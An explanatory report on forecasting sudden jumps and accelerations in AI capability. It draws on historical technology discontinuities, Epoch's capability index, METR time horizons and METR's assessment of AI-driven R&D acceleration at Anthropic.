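# Forecasting sudden jumps in AI capability from political, legal and technical signals

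## What is a jump in AI capability, and what could announce one?

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it can do, including the mathematics problems it can solve, the software it can write and the security holes it can find. Researchers track capability by giving successive systems the same tests, and over a few years the best scores usually follow a fairly regular trend. Companies, governments and safety researchers use this trend to estimate roughly when a system might carry out a cyberattack alone or do the work of the engineers who built it, and so how long they have to prepare.

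Sometimes a new AI system scores far above the trend line, or progress speeds up and stays fast. People who planned by the old trend then have less time than they expected. This is why people also look for warnings in tests of particular skills, research results, legal filings, developers' safety disclosures and government decisions.

### The size of a jump

A jump is a single step in measured capability well above what the past trend predicted for that date. A convenient way to give it a size comes from the history of technology. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a small research group collected long records of ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives and the like, and expressed each leap as the number of years by which it came early:

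size of jump = (progress made ÷ past yearly rate) − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, but a new development now takes it to 800. The old trend would have given 610 today and taken another 95 years to reach 800, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and anything above that large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to be clearly off it.

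The weakness of this measure is the past yearly rate, which depends on the curve someone chooses. For the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, AI Impacts finds eleven jumps of ten years or more using the usual straight-line or exponential trends, but none using a hyperbola, a curve that keeps steepening. A claim that AI has jumped therefore means little until the person making it specifies the trend.

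### Two yardsticks for AI

Single tests make poor trend lines because the best systems often approach full marks within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining many tests, or benchmarks, into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty is predicted to score 50%. Because the models overlap in the benchmarks they have taken, fitting all these values together puts even models that never took the same test on one scale. The record in November 2026 was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according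 to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). For comparison, GPT-4, from March 2023, is at 122 on the website Globaia's chart of the same index.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit. It grades tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. At the start of 2026, the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. By November it was about a working week, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes the figure from a press account of METR's latest update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn in the rest of its title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

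Both measures are based on performance on tests. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than the time horizon suggests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. A model's overall score can also differ from its scores in particular subjects. In the autumn, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. So a jump in the index may come mostly from one subject, and may have little effect outside the tests.

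The formula also works for AI, given a scale to measure capability. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and it held the ECI record at 169 until Claude Fable 5.2 came out 67 days later and scored 174. According to Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five points take about 130 days, so the new model came roughly two months early. That is tiny compared with the warships and far below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum, but it still has some significance when time horizons are doubling every few months.

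This figure depends on comparing scores from the same edition of the index. Epoch refits the whole index as new models and benchmarks come in, as Globaia notes, so old scores can shift by a few points. Subtracting Lee's 166 for Astra from the later 174 would wrongly give a jump of between four and five months, more than twice as large.

### Accelerations, and plain surprises

An acceleration is a lasting increase in the rate of progress. It can occur without any single model standing out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places one in April 2024, after which the best ECI score rose about 90% faster. "Break" is a useful word for either a jump or an acceleration, because nobody can tell them apart on the day a high score appears.

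A one-time jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress lead to very different forecasts. Suppose the old rate is 14 points a year and a new model lands 5 points above the trend line. If that was only a jump, the forecast for two years later goes up by 5 points. If it was also the start of a doubled rate, the forecast goes up by 33 points, because each of the two years adds an extra 14. Only results from later models can show which it was, so Bogaart and colleagues describe Claude Fable 5.2's record as above the earlier trend but "just one data point".

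More data from the same months can also change whether a rise in capability looks like a jump. Developers often use models internally that they have not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses METR's examination of Anthropic's internal models. He concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the data from the internal models rule that out and show that progress has sped up. If he is right, outsiders mistook an acceleration for a jump because they could see only some of the models.

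A surprising advance is not necessarily a jump, because surprise depends on what someone expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits forecasts its author made in January 2026 for the coming year. About a month later, the author, by then working at METR, found the forecasts on software engineering "much too conservative". AI may have risen above its trend, or the forecasts may have been below the trend to begin with. Telling which happened requires a trend written down beforehand and a measurement clearly above it. An acceleration can also fail to surprise someone. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected the acceleration they found at Anthropic, while he was not surprised by it at all.

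### Where signals come from

A signal is an observable event or measurement that is more likely if a jump is coming than if it is not. It helps to sort candidate signals by whether their origin is political, legal or technical, because each kind has different delays and can mislead for different reasons.

Technical signals come from AI models and the research around them. The two main kinds are test results and research milestones. The most important tests are for precursor abilities, which are weaker or partial skills that researchers expect to appear before more consequential ones. Scores can depend on how a test is run. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a software wrapper that rival developers could not use, and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral set-up. A forecaster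 who compares models has to use the lower score. As for research milestones, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on the day of release, claims that the company's own new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

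Legal signals become public because a rule or a court requires it. Examples include a notification that a developer must send to a regulator when a model passes some limit, and an internal email or schedule revealed in a lawsuit. Safety disclosures are closely related. A developer's policy or a law may set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which extra safeguards or reporting become compulsory, and the developer then has to state whether a model has reached it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI describing GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This disclosure is unusually relevant to forecasting an acceleration, since AI that speeds up AI research is one of the things that could cause one.

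Political signals are government actions such as export controls, which limit who may buy goods like advanced chips, and US executive orders, which let the president direct federal agencies without a new law. These actions can be useful signals because officials may know things the public does not. But they can also follow a development that is already under way, and they can be hard to interpret from outside. When three US cybersecurity bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, considered it clearly important but put off writing about it until the facts were clearer.

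Economic signals are share prices, interest rates and company revenues, which move when investors or customers change their minds about AI. They also move for other reasons. An index of US chip shares fell 12.25% on 5 November 2026, and Heffernan (2026), in *The Week Ahead on Wall Street*, connects the fall with election results and fears of limits on data centres. A forecaster may well want evidence that does not come from markets.

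### What a signal is worth

A forecast starts with the base rate, which is how often breaks happen in a given period, before considering any signal. In an invented record of 100 half-years, 10 of which ended in a break, the base rate is 10% per half-year. Someone who knows nothing else should therefore give the next half-year a 10% chance of ending in a break.

Now suppose that excited talk among researchers came before 9 of those 10 breaks, but also turned up in 81 of the 90 quiet half-years. A break then followed 9 of the 90 times the talk appeared, which is the same 10% rate as across all half-years, so hearing the talk gives the forecaster no new information. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of seeing the signal before a break, divided by the probability of seeing it when no break follows. Here it is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, and a signal with a ratio of 1 is worthless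 no matter how often it comes before a break.

Compare a signal that came before only 5 of the 10 breaks, but in just 9 of the 90 quiet periods. It misses half of what it should catch. Yet its ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5, and after seeing it the chance of a break is 5 in 14, about 36%. The other 9 of its 14 appearances were false alarms: the signal appeared and no break followed within the stated period. When breaks are rare, even a good signal can be wrong more often than right. (Bayes' rule does this arithmetic in general, and for several signals at once.)

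People who study breaks in hindsight easily overlook the 81 half-years without one. They start with the famous cases and look for what came before them, but never count how often the same signs appeared and no break followed.

Real figures of this sort are scarce, but Ho and colleagues produced some by simulation. They generated artificial benchmark scores in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, and measured how long a statistical detector took to flag the change. With moderate noise in the data, it took two to three months. They then ran the detector on artificial data without any acceleration. It falsely flagged one in 38% of cases on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At the average rate, even a detector that never missed an acceleration could not have a likelihood ratio above 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6. Ho and colleagues recommend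 using their detector to flag possible accelerations for closer study, which seems about right for a ratio of that size.

The detector also reacts only after the change has begun, so its lead time is negative. Lead time is the time between when a signal becomes visible and the break it is taken to announce. It can be hard to measure for other signals, because the break needs a date too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may take some time after a release to measure a model, or may not measure it at all. If the break is dated by a measurement made two months after release, a newspaper article from release day seems to precede the break by two months, though it predicted nothing. Unreleased models distort the dates in the opposite direction. OpenAI was using GPT-6.2 Astra internally before the public could, so a disclosure that looks prompt from outside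 may describe an ability the company has had for some time.

Finally, whether an event helps cause a break is a separate question from how well it signals one. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added for AI doubles every nine months. More computing power contributes to most kinds of advances, but it has also been growing through the quiet periods, so its growth gives little indication of when a break will come. A court exhibit describing an unreleased model, by contrast, might be very informative even though it has no effect on what the model can do.

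An event can be evidence that a jump is coming and also make one less likely. A government might restrict chip exports because its officials see a jump coming, which is a reason to expect one. But the restriction also leaves the targeted country with fewer chips, which is a reason to expect slower progress there. A forecaster who treats the restriction only as evidence will overestimate the chance of a jump in that country.

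## How often have technologies leapt ahead of their trends?

Good measurements of AI progress go back only a few years, so a forecaster who wants a base rate for sudden jumps can look to other technologies, which have much longer records. AI Impacts collected its cases of sudden progress partly to provide a starting estimate, which forecasters could then raise or lower using evidence about AI itself.

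### How AI Impacts searched

AI Impacts began its search for sudden jumps in technological progress by gathering about ninety suggestions. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and looked through Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. In December 2019 it still had around fifty suggestions to start or finish investigating.

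They then had to find ways to measure each suggestion. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, they could use the pounds ginned per worker per day, the cost of a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, or the number of injured workers. The researchers chose measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable historical data, often several for one technology. They avoided measures that would jump for trivial reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

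For each new data point, they calculated the past rate as the average progress between the previous point and some earlier one. They assumed progress was linear or exponential unless the data clearly followed another curve. Choosing the earlier point took judgement. If a measure was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, they might compare a 1992 record only with the years since 1967. They applied the cut-offs of ten years' progress at the past rate for a jump and a hundred years' for a large one. After two jumps in a row, they accepted that progress had sped up and used the faster rate from then on.

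Finally, a researcher judged which jumps were robust, meaning clearly off the earlier trend. This step excluded many jumps. The data on book production, for example, have only one point every fifty or a hundred years, so a point a century ahead of the best-guess curve is not very surprising.

### What the search found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. More than half had at least one jump, but most of the jumps were not robust.

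| | Jumps of ten years or more | Jumps of a hundred years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Number that were robust | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one robust jump | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

The 14 jumps that were both large and robust came from only ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several measures. Grace (2020) describes all ten in *Discontinuous progress in history*: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and a ceramic superconductor. She expected some errors in the data, but would have been surprised if better data added or removed more than three events.

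AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%. It calls its figures a loose upper bound on how often this happens in a typical technology, because it picked trends that looked as though they might contain a jump. A smaller bias may lower the figures, because AI Impacts followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

The 32% also covers very long periods, in some cases thousands of years. Trends averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, or one every thousand years. But 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, or about one in seventy. In a fast field where a measure gets five new records a year, 1.4% per record comes to about 7% a year, seventy times the annual figure. It isn't obvious which rate a forecaster should use for AI.

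### Which measures jump

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technological leap. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to roughly twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or over 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend.

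But there was no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb. The size of the jump from the first transatlantic telegraph also depends heavily on the measure. For a 140-character message, the jump was about 2,000 years. But the telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, and according to Grace, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

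AI Impacts found no comparable jump in its two AI trends. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no ten-year jump in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018, and progress was so regular that a four-year jump in 2008 stands out. In a 2012 image-labelling contest, a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every other team mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three, four or six years ahead of the trend, depending on whether the trend is in the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal. The contest had been running for only two years, so there was hardly a trend to compare it with.

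Grace sorted the trends to see where jumps cluster. Sixteen measured what she calls product features, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, which are desirable but not the product's main purpose. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Another six measured how well a product did its main job, such as cotton ginned per worker per day. AI Impacts found only two jumps in those six, neither of them large.

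One likely reason is that a determined builder can push a single feature to an extreme by giving up other things. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel made the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its holds never filled and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous record of about one mile, but its barrel wore out quickly and it was only accurate enough to hit a city. By analogy, a leap on one narrow AI test should be less surprising and less significant than a leap in how much useful work AI can do.

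### Could anyone have seen the jumps coming?

AI Impacts collected examples of jumps but did not test any signals. It did not count how often the same circumstances occurred without a jump, so its data can't be used to calculate likelihood ratios. Grace's clusters suggest where to look for jumps but not when to expect them, and she had mostly not investigated them in depth. The individual cases are more informative.

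She thinks that someone watching the right trends could plausibly have predicted the missile jump. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start very fast to travel far, at about 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic crossing. Before missiles, the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the ocean was an aircraft at 288 knots. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and once rockets were fast enough to cross at all, the record was bound to leap, as it did in 1957. Until then the record consisted entirely of ships and aircraft, so a forecaster could not have predicted the jump from it and would have had to track rocket speeds before rockets could cross the ocean.

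The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, came about in much the same way. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. But aircraft lacked the range to cross, and they kept getting faster in the meantime. The first to cross non-stop averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

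Physics gave a warning of nuclear weapons that past trends in explosives would not have given. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* points out that a few years before the weapons were used, even physicists generally didn't think them possible. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most physicists came to think them plausible from about 1939, about six years before their use.

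In superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, a large jump came about a year after the first warning sign. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. AI Impacts measured this as a jump equal to 26 years of progress at the earlier rate, but did not consider it robust. The discovery was surprising mainly because of the theory and because the material was a ceramic. The following year another ceramic passed 90 kelvin, a jump of 140 years.

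Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, proposes more generally that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value, but the technology then improves quickly. The first transatlantic cable worked for only about a month, and the next one, eight years later, produced another jump, equal to over a thousand years of progress at the previous rate. If the pattern is common, a crude first version is a useful signal that rapid improvement may follow. However, Korzekwa had not rigorously checked how widely the pattern holds, and a list of successful technologies leaves out the crude inventions that never improved.

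A jump may also signal faster progress to come. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41 before. She infers that further fast progress is much more likely after a jump, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

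Part of the link may come from the method. When progress speeds up, the first points on the new, steeper line are far ahead of the old one, so AI Impacts may record the start of an acceleration as a jump. Fast progress can also stop. After the Pyramid of Djoser, Egyptian builders broke the height record four more times in about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

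### A ten-year cut-off in a fast field

These numbers are hard to apply to AI because the cut-offs are in years. At about 15 ECI points a year, a ten-year jump would be a single step of about 150 points. The whole rise from GPT-4 to the November 2026 record was only 52 points. (This arithmetic combines AI Impacts' cut-off with Epoch AI's index and comes from neither organisation.)

The cut-off gives even stranger results for time horizons. If they doubled every six months, a model ten years ahead of the trend would be twenty doublings ahead, and its time horizon would be about a million times longer than expected. If the expected horizon were one working week, the model could do tasks that take a skilled person around 19,000 years.

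An AI advance could therefore be large enough to disrupt everyone's plans without counting as a jump by AI Impacts' standard. A cut-off measured in months makes more sense. Six months of progress, or 7 or 8 ECI points, would matter and could plausibly happen. Claude Fable 5.2 was about two months ahead of the trend, well short of that cut-off.

The historical base rate does not carry over to the new six-month cut-off. AI Impacts counted jumps of ten and a hundred years, often using data with years between points, which can't show how often a ship or a bridge came six months early. The 1.4% of data points refers only to jumps of a hundred years or more. The historical data support a weaker conclusion, that most new records roughly continue the trend, even in trends that researchers chose because they expected jumps.

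### Might general AI be an exception?

History would be a poor guide to AI progress if something about intelligence made sudden advances unusually likely. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven arguments for expecting such an advance around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of abilities a human has. AI Impacts found none of them convincing, though it considers the question open.

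Many of its replies rely on jumps being rare. When it wrote them, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. After the larger count, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common", which somewhat weakens these replies.

One argument for expecting a sudden jump in AI capability is that humans are vastly more successful than chimpanzees, despite being close relatives. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a version in which general intelligence is like a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the skills humans now have, such as science. A chimp-sized brain designed for those skills might be only somewhat worse at them than a human, and AI developers do design for them. Humans may also owe much of their success to language and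 shared inventions. The argument depends mainly on how much better an individual human is than an ape at particular mental tasks, which AI Impacts lists as a question for further research.

Another argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence might depend on one simple idea, so whoever finds it would gain a great deal at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, mostly without large jumps. It would reconsider if there were strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that simple inventions often cause jumps.

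Developers can also copy a trained system cheaply, so the first AGI could soon become a huge number of AGIs. But all software can be copied cheaply, and a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that already had many copies. AI Impacts concludes that copying could magnify a jump but not cause one. That seems right as long as the earlier systems were doing similar work.

The later case studies make the arguments from thresholds look stronger. A self-driving car must be good enough at everything before anyone lets it drive alone, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. An AI that replaces a human worker might likewise arrive with some abilities far above human level. AI Impacts replied that people can usually combine partial technology with human skill, as drivers already do with computer navigation, and thought the argument would need a record of similar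 jumps elsewhere. The transatlantic aircraft and the missile are quite similar cases, because each was already fast, or getting fast, before it had the range to compete.

The best-known argument is the intelligence explosion, in which AI helps to improve AI and each improvement makes the next one faster. AI Impacts objects that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow strong enough to dominate, and asks for quantitative models showing that this one would. An intelligence explosion would be an acceleration, however, so a low base rate for jumps is only weak evidence against it. Sharp changes of pace occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, slightly more than the 12 with a large, robust jump.

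## Has AI capability broken its trend, and how soon could anyone tell?

The short record of AI measurements includes one fairly well-established acceleration, in 2024, and a more disputed one that seems to have begun at Anthropic in October 2025. Two releases may also have been jumps. A useful signal should have appeared before these breaks, so their dates and sizes matter, but both are uncertain.

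### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's estimate that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 closely matches an earlier result. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the scores of the best models and found that the best fit changed slope in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. (One unit is roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.) The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch's index uses the same method and much of the same data. METR's time horizons, which come from different tasks, sped up by a similar factor of 1.75, with their doubling time falling from about seven months to four.

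The most likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a change of pace at about that time in three of the four measures it examines. It can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other changes in the same few months. Developers were also letting models use more computing power on each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts.

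The fourth measure, which Epoch AI built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, rose along a single straight line. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, anyone following only this benchmark would have missed the acceleration.

The date of the change is less certain than the change itself. The fitted bend comes about five months before the first reasoning model. This may partly be a product of the method, since two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump. If capability jumped in September, the best-fitting line might steepen in April so that it reaches the new level by then.

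### How far ahead were the first reasoning models?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, in September 2024. In Epoch AI's list of record scores, the best model had 125.8 points in March 2023 and 130.0 in June 2024, a rise of about 3.3 points a year. The record then reached 135.9 in September. At the earlier rate, those 5.9 points should have taken about 21 months, but they took less than three. By AI Impacts' formula, the jump was equal to about a year and a half of progress. Other editions of Epoch's index put the same models a few points higher or lower.

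Other past rates give very different answers:

| Past trend | ECI points a year | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Records from March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.3 | about 18 months |
| Longer trend before April 2024 | about 8 | about 6 months |
| Trend after April 2024 | about 15 | about 2 months |

(The middle rate is Epoch AI's later rate of 15 points divided by 1.9.)

The slowest rate is based on only two records. The March 2023 record, set by GPT-4, was itself probably well ahead of the trend, which makes the following period look flat. Nobody could have known the fastest rate in September 2024. Six months is probably the fairest figure, and it only just reaches a cut-off of six months' progress. Ho and colleagues' scores for o1-mini also depend on the trend used, putting it nearly two years, nine months or three months early.

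So the first reasoning models were either a moderate jump followed by faster progress, or early points on a trend that had already steepened. In either case, a forecaster who extended the old trend would have predicted too little progress, though the error would have been small at first. Ho and colleagues find that a straight-line forecast from the start of September 2024 would have "slightly underestimated" capabilities over the next year.

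### Was Claude Mythos Preview a one-off?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released on 7 April 2026, started a similar argument. Anthropic scores its models on AECI, its own version of Epoch's index, which also includes internal tests. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of these scores, they had risen in a straight line until Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February, and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, so the model was about four months early. These figures are approximate because both scores were read by eye from a graph.

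Anthropic's estimates of the new pace depended heavily on where it put the bend in the trend. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, progress sped up from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the bend one model later, at Opus 4.6, it sped up from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The larger estimate relies almost entirely on Mythos Preview, and a single model isn't enough evidence of a lasting change of pace.

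There were also ordinary explanations for a single high score. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, suggests that it may have been a fluke, or that Anthropic had been behind on the index and caught up. Anthropic may also have increased the computing power it used for training by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A company can bring forward some future progress this way, but it can't keep increasing computing power at that rate.

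The time horizons could not settle the matter either. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. When a model can do every task, its horizon has no clear upper limit, and an apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact.

Only the scores of later models could settle the question. Anthropic trained several such models over the following months, but the public could not see their scores.

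### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and data on how much Anthropic used its own AI, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's work at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

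In the main result, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in the previous year as in the two years before that.

METR's overall judgement is a little more cautious. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This wider range applies to "well-specified tasks" and allows for doubts about the index as well as statistical noise. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's team disagreed somewhat about the evidence.

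Of Anthropic's two estimates for Mythos Preview, the one with the earlier bend, 1.86, is very close to METR's 1.9, while the other, 4.28, now looks far too high. Someone who took the cautious estimate seriously in the spring would have been roughly right, but without much reason to be confident in it.

The unreleased models made the acceleration easier to distinguish from a one-off step, because their scores did not fit the single step that the public models alone suggested. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, and all three were better than anything it had released by the time of the study. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku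 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because METR added newer, unreleased models.

### How solid is the doubling?

METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, reports that almost every version showed progress at about twice the old rate. But Bot Mutiny gives a full range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and the low end would mean hardly any acceleration.

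The philosopher Toby Ord offers the strongest objection that 80,000 Hours found. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Once Ord allows for that gain, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the analysis that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is a fair description of the report, but outsiders can't check whether the unpublished evidence answers Ord's objection.

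Bot Mutiny reports that METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, in which case its earlier growth understates the normal pace. Or Anthropic's models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, so the index misses some of the improvement in Anthropic's. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but 80,000 Hours reports that he ended up convinced.

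The choice of past rate for comparison matters here as much as it did for the first reasoning models. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look more impressive. Infobae reports METR's warning that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. Naam's data on AI use at work raise a similar doubt. But the index may also miss real progress, since METR points out that growth in mathematics scores has not sped up much even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

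The evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely. A doubling is a reasonable central estimate for the company on testable tasks, but not for the whole industry. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since September 2024 covers all developers. A two-year average could hide some acceleration near the end, but not an obvious doubling a year earlier.

### Compute, or AI itself?

Faster growth in training compute would be the simplest explanation for faster progress. Anthropic had been using more compute throughout, so the old trend already includes the effect of steady growth, and compute would have had to grow faster than before to make the trend steeper. METR saw the company's figures and says it can "confidently" rule out faster compute growth as the cause, according to the news outlet KSL.

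This doesn't fully answer Ord's objection. A company's total training compute can grow steadily while one model uses an unusually large share of it. That model would then be ahead of the trend.

METR's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, and the total is 1.9 times the old rate, AI would add about 0.7 times the old rate and everything else about 0.2. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate.

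Part of the case that AI played a role is that the acceleration seems to have begun in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code for hours at a time. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it instead, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But 80,000 Hours reports that METR thinks these causes can't explain how long the acceleration has lasted.

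Interviews give more direct evidence, but they are hard to quantify. One Anthropic researcher said that colleagues could find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked. In informal polls in October, staff estimated on average that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because the company doesn't speed up as much as its individual staff do. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

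Most of this help came from AI assisting researchers rather than doing important research alone. METR saw early signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It also found no shortage of compute, data or research ideas that seemed likely to stop further progress within a year. However, its view of these limits changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in this finding.

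Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that a detailed account would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That analysis would be more useful if it included dated AECI scores for the unreleased models, so that others could try their own baselines.

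### How quickly could statistics detect an acceleration?

In the simulation by Ho and colleagues, the detector took two to three months to pick up a doubling in the pace of progress. Its method helps explain both that delay and the frequent false alarms.

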